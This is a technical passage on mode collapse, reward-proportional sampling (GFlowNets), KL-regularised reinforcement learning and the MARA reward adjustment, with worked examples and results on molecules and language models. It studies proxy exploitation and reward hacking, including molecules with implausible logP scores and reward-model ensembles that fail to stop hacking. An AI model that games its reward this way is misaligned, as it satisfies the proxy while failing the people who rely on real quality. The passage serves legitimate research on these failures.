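Earlier methods for sampling in proportion to reward treated the network as a tree, in which exactly one route leads to each object. They gave each partial object a value equal to the total reward of everything reachable from it, and chose actions in proportion to those values. In the example, R would have a value of 3 + 2 = 5 and B a value of 2 + 5 = 7. This counts RB's reward twice, once for each route.

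| Object | Reward | Routes | Target probability | Probability under the tree method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| RB | 2 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| BB | 5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 |

RB should appear two thirds as often as RR, but it appears four thirds as often. Bengio and colleagues prove that, in general, an object with n routes appears in proportion to n times its reward. According to *GFlowNet Foundations*, reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has the same bias whenever objects have more than one route.

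The number of routes grows quickly with the size of the object. A builder can assemble four different pieces in 24 orders and eight in 40,320. If both sets had the same reward, the tree method would produce the larger one 1,680 times as often. Applied to molecules, it would strongly favour large ones, whatever their quality.

### Training a network to balance the flows

With 10¹⁶ states, nobody can write the flows in a table, so a neural network estimates them. The flow-matching loss, from the 2021 paper, penalises each state along a sampled route for any difference between what flows in and what flows out:

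L(s) = (log[ε + flow into s] − log[ε + R(s) + flow out of s])².

Here R(s) is zero for partial objects, and the flow out of s counts only steps to other states. Flows near the start are far larger than flows near the end, so the loss uses logarithms to keep the early states from dominating. The small constant ε limits how much tiny flows contribute to the loss.

Suppose an untrained network estimates a flow of 1 along every step in the tile example. BB then has an inflow of 1 and a reward of 5, so its loss (ignoring ε) is (log(1/5))² = 2.59. R has an inflow of 1 and an outflow of 2, so its loss is 0.48. RB already balances by chance, because its inflow of 1 + 1 equals its reward of 2. Training adjusts the estimates to reduce these losses. When every loss is zero, the flows are consistent and the proof above applies.

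Information about rewards moves slowly under this loss. When the network discovers a high-reward object, the first update mainly corrects the flow on the last step. The state before it is now out of balance, but the network corrects that imbalance only when a later sample passes through the state, and so on back to the start. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that covers a whole route at once. It uses the forward policy P_F, which builds objects, and a backward policy P_B, which takes a finished object apart by choosing among its possible predecessors. For a route ending in x, the loss is

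L(route) = (log[Z × product of P_F over the steps] − log[R(x) × product of P_B over the steps])².

The network learns Z along with both policies. In the tile example, the forward side for the route from the start through B to RB is 10 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 1. On the backward side, the reward is 2, and the backward policy returns from RB to B half the time, which gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. The two sides are equal, so the loss is zero.

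If the two sides agree on every route, we can sum each side over all the routes to x. The forward side becomes Z times the probability of producing x. The backward probabilities of these routes add up to one, so the backward side becomes R(x). The policy therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z. When a model writes text from left to right, every partial text has only one predecessor, so the backward probability is always one and drops out.

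Trajectory balance updates the early steps immediately, but a long random route gives a noisier training signal than a single state does. Whitammer and colleagues say this may be a limitation in difficult problems.

Both losses also allow training on samples from another policy. In a policy gradient method, a solution that the current policy never produces has no effect on the update, but the balance conditions must hold on every route, however often the policy takes it. Sampling some routes more often gives their errors more weight, but the total loss is still lowest when the loss on every route is zero. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right flows and that the training policy gives every route some probability.

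Designers can therefore mix in random actions, replay old discoveries or start from existing data. *GFlowNet Foundations* warns against using only successes. If all the training examples have a reward of 1, the network has no examples of lower rewards and could learn to sample everything equally. The paper also advises against training only on the network's own samples, which may never reach some modes, or only on uniformly random ones, which would waste most of the effort.

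### Raising the reward to a power

Plain proportional sampling has a weakness in large search spaces, where mediocre objects can vastly outnumber excellent ones. If a billion objects score 0.1 and a hundred score 1, the mediocre objects have a total reward of 100 million and the excellent ones 100. Even a sampler that meets its objective exactly will therefore find an excellent object only about once in a million draws.

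The usual solution is to sample in proportion to a power of the reward. With an exponent of 10, each mediocre object has a weight of 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. The billion mediocre objects have a total weight of 0.1, compared with 100 for the excellent ones, so 99.9% of draws are now excellent. Bengio and colleagues describe the exponent as controlling how selective the generator is. An exponent of k corresponds to a regularisation strength of β = 1/k in the Boltzmann distribution with log R as the reward, because Rᵏ = exp(log R / β).

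A larger exponent also magnifies the proxy's errors. If we add one worthless object that the proxy wrongly scores 1.2, it is 1.2 times as likely to be sampled as each excellent object under plain proportional sampling, and 6.2 times as likely when the reward is raised to the tenth power.

| Exponent | Share of draws that are excellent | Flawed object's weight, relative to one excellent object | Share of draws that are the flawed object |
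|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1.2 | about 1 in 83 million |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.1 | 0.002% |
| 7 | 49% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 94% | 6.2 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 72% | 38 | 28% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 9,100 | 99% |

In this example, any exponent from 8 to 15 gives excellent objects at least 86% of the draws. The range is wide because the mediocre objects score far below the excellent ones. If they scored 0.5 instead of 0.1, the exponent would have to be about 23 before excellent objects were drawn as often as mediocre ones, and the flawed object would then be drawn about 70 times as often as each excellent one. A designer has to choose the exponent without knowing how many mediocre objects there are or how large the proxy's worst errors are.

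The earlier example with four candidates shows the same trade-off. With an exponent of 10, the policy produces A in 59% of draws, B and C in about 20.5% each, and D almost never. The average true value rises from 0.887 to 0.959 if A is sound, but falls from 0.553 to 0.370 if A is worthless.

Raising the reward to a power cannot correct an imbalance between equally good kinds of object, because proportional sampling weights each object separately, so larger families are drawn more often. If one family contains 999 near-identical molecules and another contains only one, all with the same reward, the lone molecule appears on average in one draw per thousand, whatever the exponent.

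### The 2021 grid experiments

Bengio and colleagues first tested their method on a four-dimensional grid with eight positions along each dimension. Its 4,096 cells were few enough to calculate the exact target distribution. The search started in one corner, could move only by increasing a coordinate, and received a reward when it stopped. A peak near each of the 16 corners was worth slightly more than 2.5, and the cells around it were worth slightly more than 0.5. All other cells were worth a small amount R₀, which the researchers set to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Lowering R₀ weakened the incentive to cross the middle of the grid.

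The grid is a severe test of the multiple-routes bias. In two dimensions, 2 routes lead to the nearest peak and 924 to the farthest. In four dimensions, the numbers are 24 and about 2.3 trillion. A sampler that treated the four-dimensional grid as a tree would therefore produce the farthest peak nearly 100 billion times as often as the nearest, although their rewards are equal.

The researchers compared the GFlowNet with MCMC and with two reinforcement learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), both of which can include an entropy bonus. The GFlowNet found all 16 peaks, and its samples came close to the target distribution at every value of R₀. MCMC needed exponentially more samples to reach a similar error and took much longer to visit every peak as R₀ fell.

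PPO also found every peak on this grid, but more slowly and only with an entropy bonus of 0.5, which is far larger than usual. SAC found at most 10 of the 16 peaks, even with strong regularisation.

Good coverage did not mean that most samples had high rewards. Under the reward formula as Whitammer and colleagues give it, a perfect proportional sampler with R₀ = 0.1 would take 67% of its samples from the low-reward cells and only 7% from the peaks. With R₀ = 0.001, those shares would be 2% and 24%. The crowding-out problem can therefore arise even in a search space of only a few thousand cells.

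A second grid experiment imitated the cycle of proposing, testing and learning. The proxy started with 512 scored points that covered only 4 of the peaks, and each round added 16 new ones. The GFlowNet found 10 peaks within 5 rounds. MCMC took 10 rounds to find as many, and PPO had found only 8 by the end.

Whitammer and colleagues later repeated the first experiment with trajectory balance and added a 64-by-64 grid, which has as many cells as the first grid but longer routes. All the GFlowNet losses eventually reached the same low error, but trajectory balance tended to reach it faster than flow matching.

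### The 2021 molecule experiments

The main experiment was a search for molecules that bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein involved in heart and respiratory disease. The generator built each molecule by joining up to eight building blocks from a library of 72, with 100 to 2,000 possible actions at each step. The reward came from a neural network trained on docking scores for 300,000 molecules. Most scores fell between 0 and 10, and only 233 of those molecules scored above 8.

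Bengio and colleagues trained the GFlowNet with flow matching on up to a million molecules. During training, it chose a random action 5% of the time and otherwise followed its own policy. They compared it with PPO and with MARS, an MCMC method for designing molecules. They measured variety with Tanimoto similarity, which ranges from 0 for two molecules with no structural features in common to 1 for two with identical features.

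| Method | Average reward, best 10 | Average reward, best 1,000 | Average similarity, best 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 7.64 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.62 |

The GFlowNet's molecules scored higher on the proxy and were more varied. Its best run found 2,339 different molecules scoring above 8, of which 39 were in the original data. Chemists often group molecules by scaffold, the core that remains when the side chains are removed. Among molecules scoring above 8, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 scaffolds and MARS found fewer than 100.

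The settings limit what the comparison with PPO can show. PPO had needed an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.5 to find every peak on the grid, but on molecules the weight was only 0.000001. The GFlowNet also used a reward exponent of 10, while PPO used 4 because higher values had not helped it. The result is good evidence that a GFlowNet finds more variety than nearly unregularised PPO, but it does not show how PPO would have done with stronger regularisation.

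The trained GFlowNet did not match its target exactly either. Its predicted weights rose with about the sixth power of the reward instead of the tenth, so it gave the best molecules too little weight. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues report in *GFlowState* (2026) that GFlowNet training is still hard to diagnose and can itself collapse onto one mode.

Whitammer and colleagues repeated the molecule task with trajectory balance, which ran up to five times as fast as flow matching and produced more varied molecules. They then compared methods for designing short proteins that kill microbes. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sequence would work. Each method generated 2,048 sequences, and the researchers compared the best 100 from each. They measured diversity as the average number of single-letter edits separating two sequences.

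| Method | Average reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 0.85 | 18.4 |
| GFlowNet, flow matching | 0.78 | 12.6 |
| SAC | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| Actor-critic with entropy bonus | 0.79 | 7.3 |
| MCMC | 0.75 | 12.6 |

The GFlowNet had a slightly lower reward than the two reinforcement learning methods when trained with flow matching, but it outperformed them on both measures when trained with trajectory balance. The choice of loss therefore mattered about as much as the choice between a GFlowNet and reinforcement learning.

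These rewards are all proxy scores, and a GFlowNet can exploit a poor proxy too. Bengio and colleagues also tried rewarding molecules for logP, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Ibuprofen has a logP between 3.5 and 4. The GFlowNet quickly found molecules with a logP above 20, which the researchers call biologically uninteresting.

The binding score also left out much of what a drug needs, such as low toxicity. A laboratory must be able to make a molecule before testing it, and *RGFN* (2024) reports that most machine-learning methods propose molecules that are hard to synthesise. Its GFlowNet builds molecules through a series of chemical reactions, so each one comes with a way to make it.

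One experiment in the 2021 paper did check the proxy's recommendations with a test that took more computation. The proxy was first trained on docking scores for 2,000 molecules. In each round, the generator proposed 200 more, the docking program scored them, and the proxy learned from the results. After 1,800 new evaluations, the GFlowNet's ten best molecules had an average docking score of 8.83, compared with 8.27 for MARS. Its top molecules were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.64. However, the docking scores still came from a simulation, and the comparison included no reinforcement learning method because PPO's training was too unstable to report. The researchers also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores to choose promising candidates. It performed poorly because it could generate only about 1,000 molecules in a similar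 amount of computing time.

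## The case that regularised maximisation already samples, and that its target is what needs correcting

The 2021 experiments compared GFlowNets and reinforcement learning as two different kinds of search. Another group of researchers thinks the two differ much less. In their view, reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty already trains a policy to match a distribution, but the usual settings define a distribution with only one mode, so they would keep the training method and correct the distribution.

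### How a KL penalty turns maximisation into matching

With a KL penalty, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The best policy, as stated earlier, is G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all solutions. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β log G(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z.

If we put this into J, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

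J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G).

Z depends on the reward, the reference policy and β, but not on the policy in training. Raising J is therefore equivalent to lowering the reverse KL divergence from the policy to G. This holds for every policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it also holds when a network can represent only some distributions. The network's best policy is then the distribution it can represent that is closest to G in reverse KL.

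The table shows that the identity holds for the four candidates when β = 0.1 and the reference is uniform. Here β log Z is 0.917, and in each row the objective equals 0.917 minus a tenth of the value in the last column.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | KL from reference | Objective J | KL from target G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.000 | 1.386 | 0.861 | 0.552 |
| All four equally | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.665 |
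| Target (58% A, 21% B, 21% C) | 0.957 | 0.409 | 0.917 | 0 |

The proof is older than its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to work on control as a form of inference and notes that it is mathematically the same as the argument that justifies variational inference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this to language models and interpret it as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief on new evidence. In their reading, the reference policy is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and G is the updated belief. β sets how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts this reading and describes the update as modest under a strong penalty, whereas under a very weak penalty the policy is updated as if the reward were close to certain.

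Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse under plain maximisation is a separate problem from poor exploration or a faulty reward. Even if the system explored perfectly and the reward captured human preferences exactly, the best policy would still produce only the top-scoring text. They also cite evidence that the benefit of regularised training comes from matching a target distribution. Reward training without a KL term makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent. Generative Distributional Control gets results comparable to those of reward training with a KL penalty, although it minimises forward KL to a target and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

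Their account splits training into two steps, choosing a target and approximating it, and either step can go wrong. The target doesn't have to be an exponential. To stop a chatbot from cursing, for example, a designer could give zero probability to every text with a curse word and keep the relative probabilities of all the others.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading does not make the evidence reliable or offer much guidance on settings such as β.

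### GFlowNets as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for GFlowNets, which are equivalent in general to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning if the system also receives a suitable reward at each construction step. The inventors of GFlowNets had thought that the bias towards objects with many routes ruled out a general equivalence.

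The system receives a reward of log P_B for each step, where P_B is the backward policy's probability of undoing that step, and a final reward of log R(x) for producing object x. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy follows each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward, which is R(x) times the product of the backward probabilities along the route. These products sum to 1 over all routes to x, so the policy produces x with probability proportional to R(x).

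In the tile example, the tree method counted RB's reward of 2 once for each of its two routes. If the backward policy splits evenly between the two routes, the step into RB has a reward of log(1/2), so each route's weight falls from 2 to 1. RB's total weight is then 2 out of 10, which matches its reward.

In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected total of reward and entropy bonus from that state on. Under the best policy, this equals the logarithm of the GFlowNet's flow through the state: log 4 for the partial object R, log 6 for B, and log 10 for the start. For any other policy, the value at the start is log Z minus the reverse KL divergence between the policy's and the target's distributions over routes. This is the same identity as for the KL penalty, with routes in place of answers.

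Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, extended the correction to any regularisation strength by making the step rewards scale with β. For example, setting β = 1/2 means sampling the tile objects in proportion to their squared rewards, which are 9, 4 and 25. If the reward for the step into RB stayed at log(1/2), each route to RB would have a weight of (2 × 1/2)² = 1, and RB would get 2 instead of 4. Halving the step reward makes each route's weight 2² × 1/2 = 2, which restores the total of 4. Only the sum of the corrections along a route matters, so a designer can place them anywhere on it.

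The training methods also overlap. Tiapkin and colleagues show that when a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, the average update to its forward policy under trajectory balance is a policy gradient, up to a constant factor, with log Z as the baseline. Deleu and colleagues match a more general balance loss to path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* shows a similar equivalence for fine-tuning, where a KL penalty keeps the policy near a pretrained model.

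These results change how we should read the 2021 comparisons. Tiapkin and colleagues note that the PPO and SAC baselines received no step rewards and did not use the entropy weights the equivalence requires, so their target distribution was biased. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) say that the PPO baseline had no entropy term, so its optimum was the single best object. That is nearly right for the molecule experiment, where the entropy weight was one millionth, but not for the grid experiment, where it was 0.5.

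With these corrections, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms do well as samplers. Tiapkin and colleagues tested Munchausen DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, against GFlowNets trained with three different losses. On the molecule task, it found more modes than any of the GFlowNets. On the grids, it converged faster than all of them when every method used the same fixed backward policy. When the GFlowNets could learn their backward policies, the one trained with the subtrajectory balance loss sometimes did better than Munchausen DQN.

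Zykova-Myzina and colleagues did the same for PPO, which makes several updates from each batch of samples. Their derivation adds a KL term, with a weight of 1, that keeps the policy close to the one that produced the batch. Without that term, PPO got worse as the number of updates per batch increased. The full version converged faster and with fewer samples than the standard GFlowNet losses on benchmarks ranging from artificial rewards to molecules. One reason, they suggest, is that trajectory balance trains inefficiently until it has a good estimate of log Z, while PPO can measure the current policy's return directly from samples.

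*Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) has since extended policy gradient training to samples from another policy, which the GFlowNet losses already allowed. It uses a balance condition to estimate how far the current policy is from its target.

Reward-proportional sampling is therefore a special case of regularised maximisation, in which the reward is log R, β is 1 and the reference is uniform. A "maximising" method and a "sampling" method can have the same optimum. If their results differ, the cause must be β, the reference policy, the scale of the reward, or how closely the optimiser approaches its target.

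The settings in common use differ widely. For a choice between rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, raising the reward to the tenth power, as in the 2021 molecule experiment, gives the same preference for the higher reward as β = 0.095 applied to the raw reward. The common language-model setting of β = 0.001 is equivalent to an exponent of about 950 for the same choice.

### The probability ratio of two answers

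GX-Chen and colleagues asked what the target looks like under such settings. If it has only one mode, then better optimisation will not bring variety back. Z cancels when we divide the target probability of one answer by that of another:

log(G(y₁)/G(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

Given two answers' rewards and reference probabilities, we can therefore calculate the exact ratio in which the ideal policy would sample them.

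If the reference probabilities are equal, only the rewards matter, and a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 gives the earlier ratio of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. At a billion samples a second, the lower-scoring answer would appear about once in 10²⁷ years. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because the regularised optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference can produce, but that probability can be too small for the answer to appear in practice.

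A larger β lowers the ratio but also makes poor answers more likely. To keep the ratio at 2 or below for a gap of 0.1, β must be at least 0.144. At that value, an answer that scores 0.2 is still 1/256 as likely as one that scores 1.0, and in a large search space such poor answers could make up most of the samples. GX-Chen and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a small policy over 100 outcomes. Weak regularisation left the policy with only the top outcome, while strong regularisation spread it over more of the good outcomes but also more of the bad ones.

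If the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the ratio equals the reference policy's ratio, whatever β is. This case is common in mathematics and coding, where a checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong one 0. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy, it is also 15 times as likely under the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the correct ones.

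Dymetman describes how, as β goes to zero, the target of this process becomes the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. In his example, the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers 0.25 each. Filtering raises the correct answers to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, whereas plain maximisation doesn't favour any correct answer over another. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target is therefore only as narrow as the reference model's distribution over correct answers.

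In the third case, both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two modes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05. The other has a reward of 1.0 but a log reference probability of −5.95, which makes it 6.7 times rarer under the reference. The two modes are equally likely under the target when β = (1.0 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) = 0.132.

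| β | Target probability of the higher-reward mode, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 10 billion |

The trained policies switched preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. The two modes stay within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. Each pair of modes balances at its own β, so usually no single β balances three or more modes.

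This supports an objection in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a KL penalty only opposes the pull towards collapse, and needs careful tuning to do even that. The paper replaces expected reward as the objective, while GX-Chen and colleagues keep it and adjust the rewards.

### When the network cannot match the target

The argument so far assumes that the policy can get close to its target. Dymetman shows what may happen if it cannot. Suppose that in his example the network can represent only two policies. One is close to the filtered model but gives wrong answers 7% of the time. The other gives wrong answers only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer. The narrow policy's average reward is higher by 0.05 and its KL divergence from the reference is higher by 0.78, so it scores higher on the regularised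 objective whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

With a small β, a slight gain in accuracy raises the objective more than a large gain in variety. The trained policy can collapse even if the filtered model is an excellent target, because reverse KL determines which reachable policy is closest to that target.

### Why a forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL matching

Since forward KL has a reputation for covering every mode, an obvious remedy is to reverse the penalty and maximise

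Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π_ref‖π).

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not work as the reputation suggests. At the optimum, a small shift of probability between two solutions must leave the objective unchanged, so R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) must have the same value, Λ, for every solution. The best policy is therefore

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is slightly larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four candidates with β = 0.001 and a uniform reference, this gives A 99.5% of the probability, B and C 0.25% each, and D 0.03%. B and C are far more likely than under the reverse penalty, but the policy has still collapsed onto A.

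Matching a target by forward KL means training on samples from that target, which is ordinary supervised learning on the target's own answers. The penalised objective instead averages the reward over the policy's samples and the penalty over the reference model's. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, no fixed target distribution has a forward KL whose gradient matches this objective's. Any target that made the two gradients match would have to change with the policy. Methods that train only on a model's high-scoring answers come closer to forward-KL matching, with the filtered answers standing in for samples from the target.

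In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the conference version of the work, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the divergence and argue that the field has overlooked alternatives to reverse KL as a way to keep variety.

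### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to design a better target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely under the target. It processes each batch of sampled answers as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ, above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
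3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged, and train as usual.

The new reward cancels the reference probability of every good answer y, so π_ref(y) exp(reward/β) equals π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β) and all good answers have the same target probability. Answers below the threshold keep their old weights.

In the example with two modes, the anchor is the mode with a reward of 0.75. At β = 0.1, changing the other mode's reward from 1.0 to 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.94 makes the two modes equally likely. The changes are often tiny. For example, if β is 0.001 and two correct answers both score 1, but one is 15 times rarer under the reference, that answer's reward increases by 0.0027.

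With the four candidates, a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.1, MARA's target gives A, B and C a probability of a third each and D almost none. The average true value is 0.933 if A is sound and 0.600 if A is worthless. Proportional sampling gave 0.887 and 0.553, so MARA's target is better in both cases here, mainly because it nearly excludes D.

MARA still trains only on answers that the policy produces, so it cannot raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in a batch. It also gives equal probability to each solution rather than to each kind of solution, so, like proportional sampling, it favours kinds with many members. In text, an idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one.

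### MARA on language models and molecules

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, was prompted to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number received a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several seeds and values of β, all but one of the runs with ordinary KL-regularised training ended with the model giving only one number. In many MARA runs, the model gave both about equally often and still learned the format.

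Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely than 2 under the original model. The rest must have settled on 2. The target cannot explain those runs, because with equal rewards it keeps 1 more likely than 2 at every β, so something in the training process must have contributed.

In the second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests and compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar policy gradient method. They used a reward model as the proxy and set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. A different reward model then scored ten answers to each new prompt.

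| Model | Training reward | Reward from the other model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

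MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on the reward it trained on and higher on the one it did not, as we would hope from a method that relies less on the proxy's exact ranking. But the evidence is modest. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the reverse-KL version's gains are within the noise. Neither version made the answers more varied in meaning.

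The third experiment searched for molecules that bind to a bacterial-type protease, ClpP, and that a laboratory could make. MARA modified the rewards of REINVENT, a leading reinforcement learning method for molecular design. Each run had 10,000 reward evaluations, and the table gives how many different molecules scored above a reward cutoff, averaged over five runs. The stricter task accepted only molecules that chemists could make using one common type of reaction.

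| Task and cutoff | REINVENT | MARA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| Standard, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Stricter, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Stricter, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

The gains range from 4% to 12%, but on the standard task at the 0.80 cutoff, the number of clearly different groups of molecules fell from 67 to 59. The gains also depend on the weight given to the reward, and the table uses the lowest of the three weights tested. At the middle weight, MARA found fewer molecules than REINVENT in three of the four comparisons. On the stricter task at the 0.85 cutoff, REINVENT's best result, 1,488, was higher than all three of MARA's.

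### What the threshold takes on trust

MARA's target doesn't depend on how far an answer is above the threshold, which limits the damage from a single large error. In the earlier search space, a billion mediocre objects score 0.1, a hundred excellent ones score 1, and one worthless object gets a proxy score of 1.2. With a uniform reference, a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.01, MARA's target gives the worthless object 1 draw in 101 and the excellent ones nearly all the rest. Raising the reward to a power gave the excellent objects at most about 94% of draws.

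The proxy still determines which answers are above the threshold. If it wrongly scored 1,000 worthless objects above 0.9, the excellent ones would get only 9% of draws. A threshold of 1.1 would leave only the one worthless object scored above it, and a threshold of 0.05 would let in the billion mediocre ones. Setting the threshold at a percentile of each batch, as in the chat experiment, avoids choosing a score in advance. But the threshold then rises with the policy's scores, so training still pushes the policy to increase the proxy reward.

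## The case for maximising and improving the reward instead

Proportional sampling and MARA change how a policy spreads its samples, but they do not correct the proxy's errors. A third group of researchers would rather improve the reward by lowering any score they suspect is too high, and then maximise as before.

### Putting doubt into the score

Suppose candidate A, which has a proxy reward of 1.0, is worthless with probability p. Its expected true value is then 1 − p, while B and C are still worth 0.9. A policy that maximises expected true value therefore chooses A if p is below 0.1, and B or C if p is above it. Proportional sampling has an expected true value of 0.887 − 0.333p.

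| Probability that A is worthless | Always A | Always B | Proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.853 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.553 |

In every row, the better of the two fixed choices beats proportional sampling. This holds in general because expected true value, like expected reward, is a weighted average over the solutions, and an average cannot exceed its largest value. If we can state our doubts as probabilities, random sampling cannot improve the expected true value of a single draw. A laboratory that can test several candidates can use those probabilities to pick both A and B deliberately instead of leaving the mix to chance.

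*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a paper on robot planning, notes that maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as planning with their average. It adds that this ignores uncertainty, since a guaranteed reward of 0.9 and a gamble that averages 0.9 count as equal. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes a more cautious method that treats the designer's reward function as evidence about the true one, infers a range of possible true rewards, and has the robot avoid situations where those rewards vary widely.

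For language models, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each answer's single score with a probability distribution over scores. They then imagine an adversary who can shift that distribution towards low scores, but pays a KL cost weighted by β for doing so. The worst average that the adversary can achieve is

cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

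With a very large β, this is the ordinary average. As β goes to zero, it becomes the lowest possible score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula simplifies to μ − σ²/(2β). For a candidate A that is worthless with probability 0.05, the two formulas give:

| β | Cautious reward for A | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.926 |
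| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.713 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | −1.425 |

At β = 0.1, the cautious policy favours B, although A is worth more on average. It would favour A only if the chance that A is worthless were below about 1 in 13,000. The normal approximation can even fall below zero, A's worst possible value, a problem Hahami and colleagues warn about at small β.

They also show that reading KL-regularised training as Bayesian inference gives the same formula without the two minus signs, so uncertainty raises the score instead of producing caution. At β = 0.1, A would score 0.995, above its average of 0.95.

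### When nobody can state the doubt

These calculations require a value for p, and an ordinary reward model outputs only a score. A designer might estimate p at 0.02 and always choose A, when candidates like A are actually worthless half the time. The average true value would be 0.50, compared with 0.72 for proportional sampling. Proportional sampling requires no estimate of p, and it beats always choosing A whenever the true p is above 0.17.

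The usual way to estimate uncertainty in the reward is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. A common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance of their scores from the average score. This penalises an answer that only some models rate highly, but not one they all overrate. If ten models all give A a score of 1.0, the variance is zero and A keeps its full score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. They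 attributed this partly to the members all starting from the same language model.

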